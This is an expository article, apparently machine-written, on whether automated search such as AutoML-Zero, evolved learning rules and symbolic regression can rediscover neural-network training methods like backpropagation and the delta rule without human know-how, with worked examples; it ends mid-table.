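# Can automated search rediscover how to train neural networks without human know-how?

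## How neural networks are trained, and what a training trick is

In automated machine learning, or AutoML, researchers use a program to do part of their own job. The program generates many designs for a learning system, tests each one and keeps those that do well. A design may specify the shape of a neural network, the rule that trains it, or both. People had spent decades collecting methods that work before most of these searches ran, and the searches usually use those methods. It is an open question how many of them a program could rediscover without help.

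### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a picture, and outputs numbers, such as a score for "cat". Its adjustable numbers, called weights, determine which output each input produces. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) describes the usual construction as layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear step, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can.

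Training means choosing the weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers on a set of examples, and it needs the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its entry:

w ← w − η · gradient

The small number η is the learning rate. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (Altinel, 2025) traces the method to a paper that Cauchy published in 1847.

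Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its output is w times x. If x = 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1, then the output is 2, so the error is −4 and the loss, half the squared error, is 8. The gradient is the error times x, or −8. With η = 0.1, the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the loss falls to 2.88. More steps bring w close to 3, where the loss is zero.

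With η = 0.6, the same step moves w to 5.8, the output to 11.6 and the loss to 15.68, nearly double what it was, and the next step raises the loss further. In this example, any learning rate above 0.5 makes the error grow without limit. That threshold is 2 divided by the curvature of the loss, which measures how fast the slope changes and is 4 here. A very small rate is safe but slow. Much of what people have learned about training concerns how to choose the learning rate and how to use a larger one without making the error grow.

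Real training sets are too large to process in full at every step, so people compute the gradient on a small random sample, called a mini-batch, of perhaps 64 or 256 examples. A mini-batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, but any single one differs from it randomly. Several of the methods below exist because of this noise.

### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

Backpropagation computes the whole gradient from one run forwards and one run backwards through the network. It uses the chain rule of calculus: if a affects b and b affects c, the rate at which a affects c is the product of the two rates. One could in principle find the gradient without backpropagation by nudging each weight in turn and running the network again, but with millions of weights this would take millions of runs per step.

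A small network shows the whole procedure. Let x be the list of inputs, W₁ the table of first-layer weights, w₂ the list of second-layer weights, and t the right answer. The forward pass is:

s = W₁x (apply the first-layer weights)

h = max(0, s) (apply the ReLU to each entry)

y = w₂ · h (combine the results into one output)

E = ½(y − t)² (compute the loss)

The backward pass begins with the error at the output, δ = y − t. A second-layer weight affects the output in proportion to the hidden value it multiplies, so its gradient is δ times that value:

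w₂ ← w₂ − η δ h

For the first layer, the error has to travel back through w₂ and through the ReLU. The slope of the ReLU is 1 where s is positive and 0 where it is negative; write H(s) for that list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry. The error at the hidden units is then δ w₂ ⊙ H(s), and each first-layer weight changes in proportion to that error times the input it multiplies:

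W₁ ← W₁ − η (δ w₂ ⊙ H(s)) xᵀ

Both updates use the weights from before the step. In deeper networks, the same rule repeats layer by layer. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the general form, in which the error at a layer is a weighted sum of the errors in the next layer, multiplied by the slope of the activation function.

For example, let x = (1, 2), let the two rows of W₁ be (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1), and let w₂ = (2, 1) and t = 2. Then s = (1.5, −1), h = (1.5, 0), y = 3 and δ = 1. With η = 0.05, w₂ becomes (1.925, 1) and the first row of W₁ becomes (0.4, 0.3). The second row does not change because its unit was switched off. The output is now 1.925, and the loss has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.003.

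The second-layer update is useful by itself, since a network that leaves W₁ at random values and adjusts only w₂ still improves, though less. The first-layer update is harder to find because it must combine the error, the second-layer weights, the ReLU slope and the input, all in the right places.

### Tricks that change the step

Someone who knew calculus could derive backpropagation without training a network, but most of the practice around it did not develop that way. Here, a training trick is a method that improves training and that people adopted mainly because it did well in experiments. Some tricks had a theory behind them from the start, some acquired one later, and a few still have several competing theories.

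Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company decides which changes to make to the training recipe for a language model with 501 billion weights. The team tests every proposed change on models of increasing size, estimates how much computation the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, and divides that by the computation the new recipe used. A ratio above 1 is a gain, but the team treats differences under 5 per cent as noise. It accepts a change only if the gain holds across these sizes without harming stability or later test results.

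Momentum is among the oldest tricks. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey*, credit it to Polyak in 1964. Instead of following the latest gradient alone, the weights move with a velocity v that accumulates past ones:

v ← γv − η · gradient, then w ← w + v

Plain gradient descent zigzags across a steep valley in the loss and moves slowly along its floor. With momentum at the usual setting of γ = 0.9, the step grows to as much as ten times the plain step when the gradient keeps pointing the same way, and shrinks to about half of it when the gradient flips sign every time.

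Learning-rate decay lowers η as training goes on. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, explain the motive with a standard bound for simple bowl-shaped losses. After t steps at a constant rate, the expected distance above the lowest loss is at most

(1 − ημ)ᵗ D² + ησ²

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, μ measures curvature and σ² the noise in the gradient. A large η shrinks the first term quickly but inflates the second, so it pays to begin high and end low. Without decay, the weights go on jittering around a good solution and never settle into it. The theory left the details open, and practice filled them with habit: language-model developers commonly let the rate fall to a tenth of its peak along a cosine curve. When Bergsma's team compared schedules over hundreds of models, a straight line down to zero did better. A model of 610 million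 weights reached a lower loss on 80 tokens (word pieces) per weight with that schedule than on 200 with a decay to a tenth.

Warm-up does the reverse, raising η from near zero over the first steps of a run. Training that begins at the full rate may diverge, as in the example with η = 0.6. According to *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024), the main benefit of warm-up is that training stays stable at a higher peak rate. Warm-up is perhaps the purest example of a trick. In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) still described it as ubiquitous but poorly understood. Earlier explanations involved unreliable gradient statistics in the first steps or the placement of normalisation layers. They propose instead that early in training, curvature falls roughly linearly with the loss, so the largest safe step grows. They found this pattern in language models of 70 to 410 million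 weights, and a schedule based on it matched a carefully tuned warm-up.

Gradient clipping protects training from occasional very large gradients. If a gradient is longer than a threshold c, the training program scales it down to length c without changing its direction. With c = 1, for example, a gradient of (30, 40) becomes (0.6, 0.8). *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) proposed the rule for networks that process sequences, where gradients can suddenly become very large and one bad step can undo a lot of progress. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls clipping "inelegant but ubiquitous" and warns that its side effects are hard to analyse. Gradient normalisation rescales every gradient to the same length, including small ones, so that steps don't shrink where the slope is shallow.

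AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models (an optimizer being the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), gives each weight its own step size. It keeps two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first; dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t corrects this and gives m̂ and v̂. (This v has nothing to do with the velocity in momentum.) With θ for the weights, the update in Bergsma's notation is:

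θₜ = (1 − ηλ) θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero. At the first step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the size of g, so the gradient part of the update moves each weight by almost exactly η, whether its gradient is 100 or 0.001. Under plain gradient descent, a single learning rate would be too large for a weight with a gradient of 100 or too small for one with a gradient of 0.001.

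The W in AdamW marks a correction from *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017). Common versions of the earlier optimizer Adam added weight decay, the pull towards zero, to the gradient, so the division by √v̂ weakened it for weights with large gradients. Moving the decay outside the division, which shifts one term in one line of code, cut test error on image recognition by about 15 per cent in relative terms.

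Weight averaging makes predictions with a running average of the weights over many training steps instead of the final weights. The final weights contain noise from the last mini-batches, which averaging reduces. Averaging can replace learning-rate decay, though Bergsma and colleagues note that it typically works less well.

### Tricks that change the network

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at every training step. Adding random noise to the inputs or hidden values has a similar effect. Without dropout, a large network trained on few examples tends to fit the quirks of those examples and then do badly on new ones. There is less need for dropout when a model passes over a huge body of text only once or twice, because it has less opportunity to memorise the text. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) set dropout to zero in its language-model experiments.

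Weight initialisation sets the values of the weights at the start of training. In the equations above, if W₁ and w₂ are both zero, then h and both gradients are also zero, and the weights never change. If all hidden units start with equal weights, they receive equal updates and stay identical. The weights therefore start at random values, and their scale also matters. A unit that sums 1,000 inputs of variance 1, with weights of variance 1, produces an output of variance 1,000. Ten such layers, ignoring the ReLU, raise the variance to 10³⁰. Dividing the variance of the weights by the number of inputs keeps the signal at a steady size. The Beam model uses this method, called fan-in initialisation.

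Even with good initial weights, the signal can drift in size as training changes them. Normalisation layers correct this drift during the forward pass. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each unit's values over the mini-batch and divides by their spread. Layer normalisation does the same across the units for a single example. RMSNorm, the variant in Beam, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Without such layers, a learning rate that suited the network at the start may be far too high later.

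A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + f(x) instead of f(x). In a deep network without skip connections, the error is multiplied at every layer on its way back and can fade away or blow up, and very deep networks may end up with a higher loss than shallower ones even on their training examples. The added x gives the error a path with slope 1. But it also makes the sum grow with depth, because n independent outputs of equal size add up to √n times that size. Reflection AI corrects this side effect by dividing the running sum by √n.

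Practitioners use many of these tricks together. The recipe in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) combines AdamW, clipping at length 1, warm-up over the first 1 per cent of training, cosine decay to zero and initial weights scaled to the width of the network. The paper describes the source of this know-how as "the best practices shared publicly and found internally".

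### Random search and evolutionary search

A program that searches for such methods needs a search space, which is the set of all candidates it can express, and a score, which is the number it uses to rank them. A candidate might be a learning rate, a formula for updating weights, or a complete program.

Random search repeatedly draws a candidate at random from the search space, scores it and keeps the best so far. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones, so if one candidate in ten million is good enough, the search needs about ten million draws on average to find one.

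Evolutionary search keeps a population of scored candidates and repeatedly makes new ones by altering the better ones. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a search for entire learning programs, used a version called regularised evolution. Each cycle discards the oldest candidate and chooses a parent by tournament selection, which takes the best of a small random sample. Suppose the population holds five candidates, A to E from oldest to newest, with accuracies of 50, 61, 55, 70 and 58 per cent. The search discards A, then picks three of the remaining four at random, say B, C and E. B scores best and becomes the parent. The search copies B, makes a random change to the copy (it might insert an instruction, delete one, or alter a number), scores the result and adds it to the population as F. D, the most accurate of the original five, was not sampled this time but may become the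 parent in the next cycle. D will eventually be discarded as the oldest, and its advantage can then survive only in its altered copies.

Thousands or millions of such cycles can build a method that a single random draw would be very unlikely to produce, as long as the partial versions already score better than their rivals. Selection can't build up a trick step by step if the trick helps only once it is complete, or only in networks far larger than the search has the compute to train.

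Which of these methods would a system rediscover if it had plenty of computing power and could write and score programs, but had no record of machine-learning practice?

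## What counts as rediscovery without human know-how

A search has rediscovered a training trick if its output contains a part that does the same job, training gets worse without that part, and nobody gave the search the part or a design that includes it. This definition applies to one part at a time, because most searches start with some of the know-how and can at best find the rest. A claim about a whole method, such as "the search found Adam", is usually too coarse to check.

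Choosing good numbers for a known method is tuning. In *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules with Fixed Depth*, Finkelstein and Brum (2026) tuned eight standard optimizers before comparing them with update rules their program had found. For AdamW they tried every combination of five learning rates, four values of ε, three values each of β₁ and β₂, and four strengths of weight decay, for a total of 720 settings. All of these are still AdamW, even though the best may train far better than the worst.

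Tuning a rule's numbers starts to count as discovery when those numbers determine the rule's form. If an update rule is a sum of ten terms, setting a coefficient to zero deletes a term, so a program that only adjusts coefficients can still turn one rule into a different one. Bengio, Bengio and colleagues (1997), in *On the Optimization of a Synaptic Learning Rule*, treated the rule as a function with adjustable parameters and chose them using standard optimisation methods. How much such a program can discover depends on how many distinct rules its formula can express.

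A search can also assemble a known method from ingredients that already contain most of it, in which case it deserves credit only for the assembly. Finkelstein and Brum gave their program 22 ingredients, among them the velocity from momentum, Adam's corrected averages m̂ and v̂, and the entire step of an older optimizer called AdaDelta. A program that adds this step to the old weight reproduces AdaDelta in one operation. Dividing m̂ by √v̂ takes slightly more work, but the two averages already contain most of the idea behind Adam.

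Recall is different again: a language model that has read about Adam can write it down without searching for anything.

### Five conditions

Five conditions determine whether a search can rediscover a trick and whether the rediscovery would count. They concern the search space, the starting point, the score, the scale and the searcher.

A search can find a training trick only if its search space contains it. People choose the components of that space, and they tend to choose ones they know are useful. Real and colleagues point out that human-designed components bias a search towards human-designed algorithms. They also cite comparisons in which advanced search methods often did only marginally better than random sampling on the same space. If random sampling does almost as well, good designs must be common in the space, and most of the credit belongs to whoever designed it. Omissions also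 put human know-how into the space, since a designer who knows which five quantities are useful can leave out the thousands that are not.

The line between mathematics and know-how is unclear. Multiplication is clearly mathematics and a running average of squared gradients is clearly know-how, but the gradient is somewhere in between. Although calculus defines it, using it to change the weights is the core of how people train neural networks. A search that is given gradients may still rediscover momentum, but it can't rediscover gradient descent in any interesting sense.

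To count as rediscovery, a search must start from something that doesn't already contain the technique it finds. Empty programs and random strings meet this condition. A search that begins from an existing design starts with all the human know-how in that design, however much it later rearranges the pieces. The search that produced the optimizer Lion, for example, began from AdamW. Default values can also carry human know-how, and they are easier to overlook. Finkelstein and Brum describe the initial values of their constants as arbitrary, but these include β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the usual settings for Adam.

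A search can rediscover a training trick only if the trick improves the score. Warm-up, for instance, keeps some networks from diverging early in training. If the proxy task uses a network so small that it trains safely at the full learning rate from the first step, warm-up only slows training, and the search will discard it. People can therefore influence what a search finds through their choice of proxy tasks, without changing the search space.

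Researchers can also steer a search by deciding what counts as partial success. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Learning Rules for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Radi and Poli evolved update rules for networks whose units are either on or off. They tried each rule twenty times on exclusive-or, a task in which the output should be 1 only if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and counted the successes. A rule that never succeeded would have scored zero however close it came, so they gave such rules a fraction of a point that depended on their average error. This was sensible, but it relied on human judgement about what counts as progress.

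A method found on the proxy task must also work on the target task. Human knowledge usually enters this step after the search has finished. Suppose a search produces ten candidates and one of them looks like momentum. A researcher who knows that momentum works in large networks will pick that one to write up, but that knowledge comes from decades of other people's experiments, not from the search. A system without it would have to test all ten candidates on large networks, which takes a lot of compute.

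A search rediscovers a training technique without human know-how only if knowledge of that technique was not built into the search. Random changes to a string of bits contain no knowledge of machine learning. However, a person may use such knowledge to make the program propose some changes more often than others, and a language model's proposals draw on the literature it was trained on.

If the search space, the score or the scale is wrong, the search finds nothing, or finds something that breaks in a larger network, and people notice. If the starting point contains human know-how, or the searcher already has it, the failure is harder to notice because the result looks like a genuine rediscovery.

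### Evolving the delta rule

One early experiment is small enough to judge in full. Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, began with networks that had no working rule for learning and tried to evolve one. (David Chalmers later became known as a philosopher of mind.)

Each network had a single layer of weights, which connected between two and seven inputs, plus one constant input, to one output unit. The output unit added up its weighted inputs and squashed the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Take one weight w, and let a be the value of its input, o the output of the network and t the right answer. After every training example, the candidate rule changed w by

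Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot)

The bracket contains each of the four quantities and every product of two different ones. A candidate's genome was a 35-bit string encoding the eleven numbers k₀ to k₁₀. Five bits set k₀ to zero or a positive or negative power of two from 1/256 to 64. Each of the other ten numbers had three bits, which set it to 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4.

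People already knew a good rule for such networks, the delta rule, also called the Widrow–Hoff rule:

Δw = η a(t − o)

The rule raises the weights of the active inputs if the output is too low and lowers them if it is too high. It has the same form as the second-layer update in backpropagation, with the input a in place of the hidden value h. Setting k₀ = 4, k₈ = −2, k₉ = 2 and everything else to zero in the genome gives Δw = 8a(t − o). For example, if the right answer is 1 and the output is 0.75, the weight of an input that is on rises by 2, while the weight of an input that is off does not change.

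Each run of the search used twenty tasks from a pool of thirty. All thirty were linearly separable, which means that a single layer of weights can get every example right. One task was to report whether the fifth input was on, and another was to recognise one particular pattern. To score a rule on a task, the program gave a network random weights between −1 and 1, applied the rule while going through the examples ten times, and then measured the remaining error. A score of 50 per cent was chance and 100 per cent was perfect. The rule's fitness was its average score over the twenty tasks.

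The search kept a population of forty genomes, all random at the start. In every generation, genomes with higher fitness tended to leave more copies. Eighty per cent of the copies then swapped a stretch of bits with a partner, and every bit had a 1 per cent chance of flipping. The best genome always left a copy. A run usually lasted 1,000 generations.

At the start, every rule scored between 40 and 60 per cent. After 1,000 generations, the best rules from ten runs averaged 92.3 per cent, with a low of 79.2 and a high of 98.3. Two of the ten runs ended on the delta rule, which scored 98.0 per cent with a learning rate of 4 and 89.6 per cent with a rate of 1. Chalmers estimates that perhaps a fifth of all runs with similar settings found the delta rule.

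The ten winners averaged 91.9 per cent on tasks that their runs had not used, almost as good as before. This depended on having many tasks. When a run used only one, its winner averaged 89.7 per cent on that task and 53 per cent, barely above chance, on new ones. With about ten tasks, the gap almost closed.

### How much of the delta rule the search found

The search began without human know-how, since the initial random bit strings contained no working learning rule. Its operations of copying, swapping and flipping bits also require no knowledge of neural networks.

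Knowledge of existing learning rules did shape the search space. Chalmers chose single-layer networks partly because a powerful rule for them, the delta rule, already existed. He let the formula use only quantities available at the connection itself and stopped at products of two, which is just enough to express the delta rule's a(t − o). He admits that the rule's presence in this space is not "entirely coincidental", but argues that such a simple rule can be included without very arbitrary rigging. Evolving backpropagation, by contrast, would in his view require either a highly complex encoding or one "rigged in advance to allow backpropagation as a possibility".

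There are 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, possible genomes, and 23,040 of them encode the delta rule at some positive learning rate. The eight unused coefficients can each encode zero in two ways, which gives 256 combinations, and k₀, k₈ and k₉ have 90 suitable combinations of values. A random genome therefore encodes the delta rule about once in 1.5 million draws. A run scored at most 40,000 genomes, and that many random draws would include the delta rule less than 3 per cent of the time. Evolution found it in about 20 per cent of runs, so selection clearly helped. But the experimenter had defined the search space, which included the delta rule and was small enough for a modern computer to score every genome in it.

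The score rewarded generally useful rules only because it averaged over many tasks. Runs with a single task also had high scores, and they produced rules that were useless on other tasks. Someone with no experience of machine learning might well have used one task and stopped there. But the paper varies the number of tasks and shows the effect, and a search program could make the same check on the rules it finds.

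The experiment gives no evidence about scale, because it tested new tasks but no larger networks. The delta rule works well with many more than seven inputs, but people knew that from other work. The rule also cannot train hidden layers by itself, because it compares each output with a right answer and hidden units have no right answers. Tests on single-layer networks would not reveal this limit.

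The search found which two of ten terms to keep and that their coefficients should be equal and opposite. Nobody had built either result into the search. But people had already decided that a learning rule should be a formula for changing weights, that the same formula should apply to every connection, and that the correct output should be one of its variables. This counts as rediscovery, but only of a small part of the delta rule.

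### Searches with richer ingredients

A fixed formula limits any search of this kind. Genetic programming loosens that limit by evolving formulas of varying size and shape. *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule* (Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier, 1994) applied it to find the form of a learning rule and the number and values of its parameters. The best rule found outperformed backpropagation on a set of tasks. According to a note by W. Langdon, who compiled a bibliography of genetic programming, the rule was much like backpropagation, but with the derivative cubed.

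In backpropagation, the change in a weight is proportional to its input, to the error at the unit it feeds, and to the slope of that unit's activation function. For the S-shaped function in these networks, the slope is o(1 − o), which is 0.25 for a unit with output 0.5 and 0.09 for one with output 0.9. At equal errors, ordinary backpropagation changes the first unit's weights 2.8 times as much. Cubing the slope raises this ratio to about 21, so learning concentrates on units with outputs near 0.5.

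The program was given the ingredients of backpropagation, which weakens the case for calling its improved version a rediscovery. According to Radi and Poli, it received the input, the error and the slope, along with algebraic operations. Multiplying the three quantities together gives backpropagation. They call this "a very strong search bias" and add that the tests covered only one very specific problem. Real and colleagues say the network had four neurons. The objection about inputs also partly applies to Radi and Poli's own program, because for hidden layers it received the weighted sum of errors from the layer above. Passing that sum backwards is the step that makes backpropagation hard to find.

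The 2026 search covers a far larger space. Finkelstein and Brum used symbolic regression, which looks for a formula by combining quantities and operations. They allowed 22 quantities and 14 operations and fixed the depth of each formula at five nested operations, which gives about 1.7 × 10⁶⁵ possible update rules. They ran thirty searches, one for each pairing of ten target functions, such as Newton's law of gravitation, with three small networks. Each candidate rule trained a network for ten epochs, or passes through the data, and was scored by the remaining error. In 25 of the thirty searches, they found a rule that beat the best tuned standard optimizer.

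That comparison probably makes the new rules look better than they are. The tuning capped Adam's learning rate at 0.0001, and Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the weights may hardly have moved in ten epochs. The new rules could use a learning-rate constant that began at 0.5. Neither Adam nor AdamW was the best standard optimizer in any of the thirty cases.

The paper reports that several of the rules resemble familiar designs, though it does not claim to have recovered any known optimizer exactly. The rules contain momentum-like terms, adaptive normalisation and scaling by variance, and the paper notes that nothing in the search enforced these structures. But momentum's velocity and the running averages were on the list of ingredients, so the search was recombining parts it had been given. It could not have rediscovered AdamW, because AdamW needs a formula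 of depth six, by the paper's count, and the ingredients included no coefficient for weight decay.

The score is a further problem, because each search used only one function and one network. When Chalmers evolved rules on a single task, they scored 53 per cent on other tasks. Finkelstein and Brum did start some searches with the winning rules from earlier ones, but evolution kept changing those rules, so this is little evidence of whether any single rule transfers. Four of the five failures came from the largest of the three networks. Finkelstein and Brum call the paper preliminary, which seems right.

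A search's independence from human know-how depends on how much know-how each ingredient of its search space already contains. The space can grow from billions of candidates to 10⁶⁵ without making the search more independent.

### Finds that nobody recognises

A search may find something that works and that no one can match to a known method. There is an example in the results of the 1990 experiment. Three of the ten runs ended on exactly the same rule, and it was not the delta rule:

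Δw = ¼(−a − 2o + 4t − 2ao + 4at − 2ot)

This rule scored between 92.9 and 94.3 per cent, and Chalmers does not discuss it. Substituting the possible values shows roughly how it works. If the input is off, the weight changes by 1 − o when the right answer is 1 and by −o/2 when it is 0, so the rule corrects errors but raises the weight more strongly than it lowers it. If the input is on, the weight rises by at least ¼ when the right answer is 1 and falls by at least ¼ when it is 0, even if the output is already correct.

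Whether a search has rediscovered something depends on the historical record as well as on what the search found. If a search produced an unfamiliar formula and someone later found that formula in an old paper, the result would become a rediscovery, although nothing about the search would have changed. For a system that has lost the record, it matters more whether its networks train, so an unfamiliar rule that trains them well would be enough. But it would be wrong to count such a rule as a recovered trick until someone has shown which trick it is.

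Reading the formula is only one way to show that. Real and colleagues note that when a search produces an optimizer as a set of numbers or a neural network, it may work well but be hard to interpret. One can still measure its behavior. If its steps grow with the gradient up to some size and no further, it clips, whatever its internal numbers look like. Swapping in ordinary clipping and finding that training goes equally well would confirm this.

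*Dynamical transitions in the evolution of learning algorithms by selection*, another study that used genetic programming, identified evolved structures by their function in this way. Some combinations of variables and operators measured surprise, the gap between a prediction and the correct output on a single example. Others measured how well the learner was doing overall, and the program could use them for annealing, which means taking smaller steps as it improves, a form of learning-rate decay. The structures that measured performance always spread after those that measured surprise. This order would make sense if measuring performance only helps once the program can respond to single errors.

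### Finds that appear after simplification

The highest-scoring rule among the ten runs, with 98.3 per cent, came out of the search as

Δw = 4(o − t − 2ao + 2at)

which is hard to recognise. Chalmers factors it into 8(a − ½)(t − o), and it is now plainly a relative of the delta rule. The difference is that it also moves the weights of inactive inputs, in the opposite direction to those of active ones. Factoring does not change what a formula computes, so the rule belongs entirely to the search, and the person contributed only the recognition. Someone who had never heard of the delta rule would probably have kept this version, and on these tasks would have lost nothing.

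Other simplifications are less innocent. Radi and Poli print their evolved rules "after manual simplification" and observe that every rule for the output layer contains the delta rule. One of them is, up to a constant,

Δw = (t − o)(a − 0.5)(a − 0.1)

Here a is always 0 or 1, so the two brackets multiply to 0.45 for an active unit and 0.05 for an inactive one. The delta rule would give the inactive unit zero. Calling this the delta rule ignores the small weight changes that the delta rule would not make. That may be a fair description, but a person who removes those changes has changed the method. If the edited rule trains better, the improvement came from that person's knowledge of what the rule was supposed to look like.

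Running the raw and simplified versions of a rule on the same tasks can show whether the simplification changed what the rule does. If both versions always make the same changes to the weights, as they do after factoring or after removing instructions that have no effect, the search keeps the credit for the whole rule. If they differ, the search should get credit only for what the raw version achieves. The same check applies to Lion, because people produced its familiar short form by removing redundant code from the program that the search found.

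## Search from basic arithmetic: AutoML-Zero and backpropagation

The searches described so far started with a neural network and looked only for a rule to change its weights. AutoML-Zero started without a network or a gradient. Real and colleagues at Google supplied only a list of simple mathematical operations and a way of scoring candidates, so the search had to find the model, its starting weights and the rule for training it.

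In AutoML-Zero, backpropagation appeared in a search that used a hand-picked list of operations. A broader search that began with empty programs found other techniques, and learning-rate decay appeared in searches that began from a working network. Some summaries conflate these three experiments and say that backpropagation evolved from nothing.

### Programs in three parts

Each candidate is a short program with three functions that share a small memory. Setup runs once and can fill the memory with starting values. Predict receives the inputs of one example and computes an output. Learn then receives the right answer and can change anything in memory. The memory has separate numbered slots for scalars (single numbers, named s0, s1 and so on), vectors (lists of numbers, v0, v1) and matrices (tables of numbers, m0, m1). If an example has 16 inputs, every vector has 16 entries and every matrix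 is 16 by 16.

An instruction applies one operation to some slots and writes the result to another, as in s4 = s0 − s1. Real and colleagues chose 65 operations by imagining a school curriculum that stops just before calculus. The list covers arithmetic, trigonometry, exponentials and logarithms, products of vectors and matrices, minimum and maximum, mean and standard deviation, and random draws. Few schools teach the outer product of two vectors, but none of the operations is specific to machine learning. The list has no derivatives, so a program that follows a gradient has to compute it from the listed operations. The maximum and the Heaviside step are convenient, though, because they give the ReLU and its slope H(s).

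To score a program, the evaluator sets the memory to zero and runs Setup. For each training example, it puts the inputs in v0, runs Predict, takes the number in s1 as the prediction, puts the right answer in s0 and runs Learn. In yes-or-no tasks, it also converts s1 to a probability before running Learn. After training, it runs only Predict on new examples. The program's score is its median accuracy over several tasks.

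This loop contains some human know-how. People decided that a learner should handle one example at a time, predict before it gets the answer, and be scored on examples it has not trained on. The evaluator also stopped any program that ran more than four times as long as a plain neural network trained by gradient descent, a limit that someone who had never seen such a network would have had to guess.

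The search itself is the regularised evolution described earlier, with ten programs in each tournament. Nine times out of ten, the copy of the winner gets one of three mutations, all equally likely:

- insert a random instruction or delete one, with deletion twice as likely so that programs don't grow without need
- replace all the instructions in one function with random ones
- change one argument of one instruction, such as the slot it reads from, or a constant, which the search multiplies by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 and occasionally flips in sign

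None of these mutations favours instructions that people know to be useful.

Much of the engineering aimed to reduce the time spent on hopeless or repeated candidates. Many mutations have no effect, for instance because they write to a memory slot that nothing reads. The evaluator therefore trains each new program on ten examples, tests it on ten more and turns the twenty predictions into a fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches one of the 100,000 in its store, the evaluator reuses the old score. Reusing scores made the search four times as fast. The duplicate stays in the population because two programs that behave identically now may behave differently after the next mutation.

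Hurdles saved more time by stopping a program's training early if its accuracy was below the 75th percentile of the distinct accuracies in the population. This raised the number of programs tested per second by another factor of five. Each processor core evolved its own population, regularly sent some of its programs to a central server and received random programs from all the other cores in return. A single core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

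In a reduced version of the image search with 1,000 processes, none of 30 runs without these measures beat a plain neural network. With all the measures in place and handwritten digits added to the photographs as training data, 53 per cent of runs did. That share fell to 10 per cent with 100 processes and to zero with 10.

### One program in ten million

Real and colleagues also drew programs at random to measure how rare good ones are. They used some of the easiest tasks in machine learning. Each example had eight random inputs, and the right answer was a weighted sum of them, with different weights in every task. A program passed if its error was lower than that of a hand-coded linear model trained by gradient descent. About one random program in ten million passed.

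They tested four variants of this problem, and in the hardest, acceptable programs were as rare as one in 10¹². At 10,000 programs a second, a single core would need about three years to find one. The article *Beyond Neural Architecture Search* attributes the one-in-10¹² figure to a weighted sum plus a constant. But it also presents both densities as the odds of finding a model for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, although neither was measured on photographs.

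They also come from a search space that people had already narrowed. The random programs could use only the operations needed for a solution, and each function had exactly as many instructions as in the known solution. Without these restrictions, random search would have found nothing. Good programs must be far rarer in the full space of 65 operations and variable lengths.

One reason is that most small changes to a working program ruin it, as Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guided Evolution with Binary Discriminators for ML Program Search*. They contrast such spaces with a popular benchmark for network architectures, where more than 30 per cent of all candidates are within six mutations of the best one. Random search does well on that benchmark but fails in AutoML-Zero's space.

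Evolution can succeed in such a sparse space because it can find a program's parts one at a time. Suppose a program needs six particular lines, and a random line is the right one once in a hundred times. Drawing all six together takes 100⁶, or 10¹², attempts on average. If every correct line raises the score and the search keeps it, each line takes about 100 attempts, and the whole program about 600.

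Actual programs fall between these extremes, since many lines are useless until another line is in place. On the plain weighted sum, evolution produced acceptable programs at five times the rate of random search. The advantage grew with task difficulty, and Real and colleagues say it can reach a factor of tens of thousands.

### Backpropagation from a teacher's data

In the first of the three experiments, the training data came from another neural network, called a teacher. It had eight inputs, a hidden layer of eight ReLU units and one output:

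t = u · max(0, Mx)

where the entries of the matrix M and the vector u are random numbers. The search had to find a program that could reproduce the teacher's answers from examples.

When Real and colleagues scored programs on a single teacher, the search found the right form of prediction and wrote the teacher's weights into the program as constants. The program didn't need to learn, because the same weights were correct for every example. When they used up to 100 teachers, each with its own weights, constants that suited one teacher were wrong for the others, so only a program that adjusted its weights to the examples could do well on most teachers. Chalmers had seen the same effect in 1990, when rules evolved on one task were useless on the next.

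With many teachers, the search produced a two-layer network and a rule for training it. Setup initializes both layers with small random weights and sets the learning rate. The rest of the program appears below, next to the textbook version. As in the first section, s is the list of weighted sums at the hidden units and δ = y − t is the error.

| Line found by the search | Textbook version | Match |
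|---|---|---|
| v6 = dot(m1, v0) | s = W₁x | exact |
| v7 = maximum(0, v6) | h = max(0, s) | exact |
| s1 = dot(v7, v4) | y = w₂ · h | exact |
| v3 = heaviside(v6) | H(s), the slope of the ReLU | exact |
| s1 = s0 − s1 | t − y, which is −δ | exact |
| s2 = s1 * s3 | −ηδ | exact |
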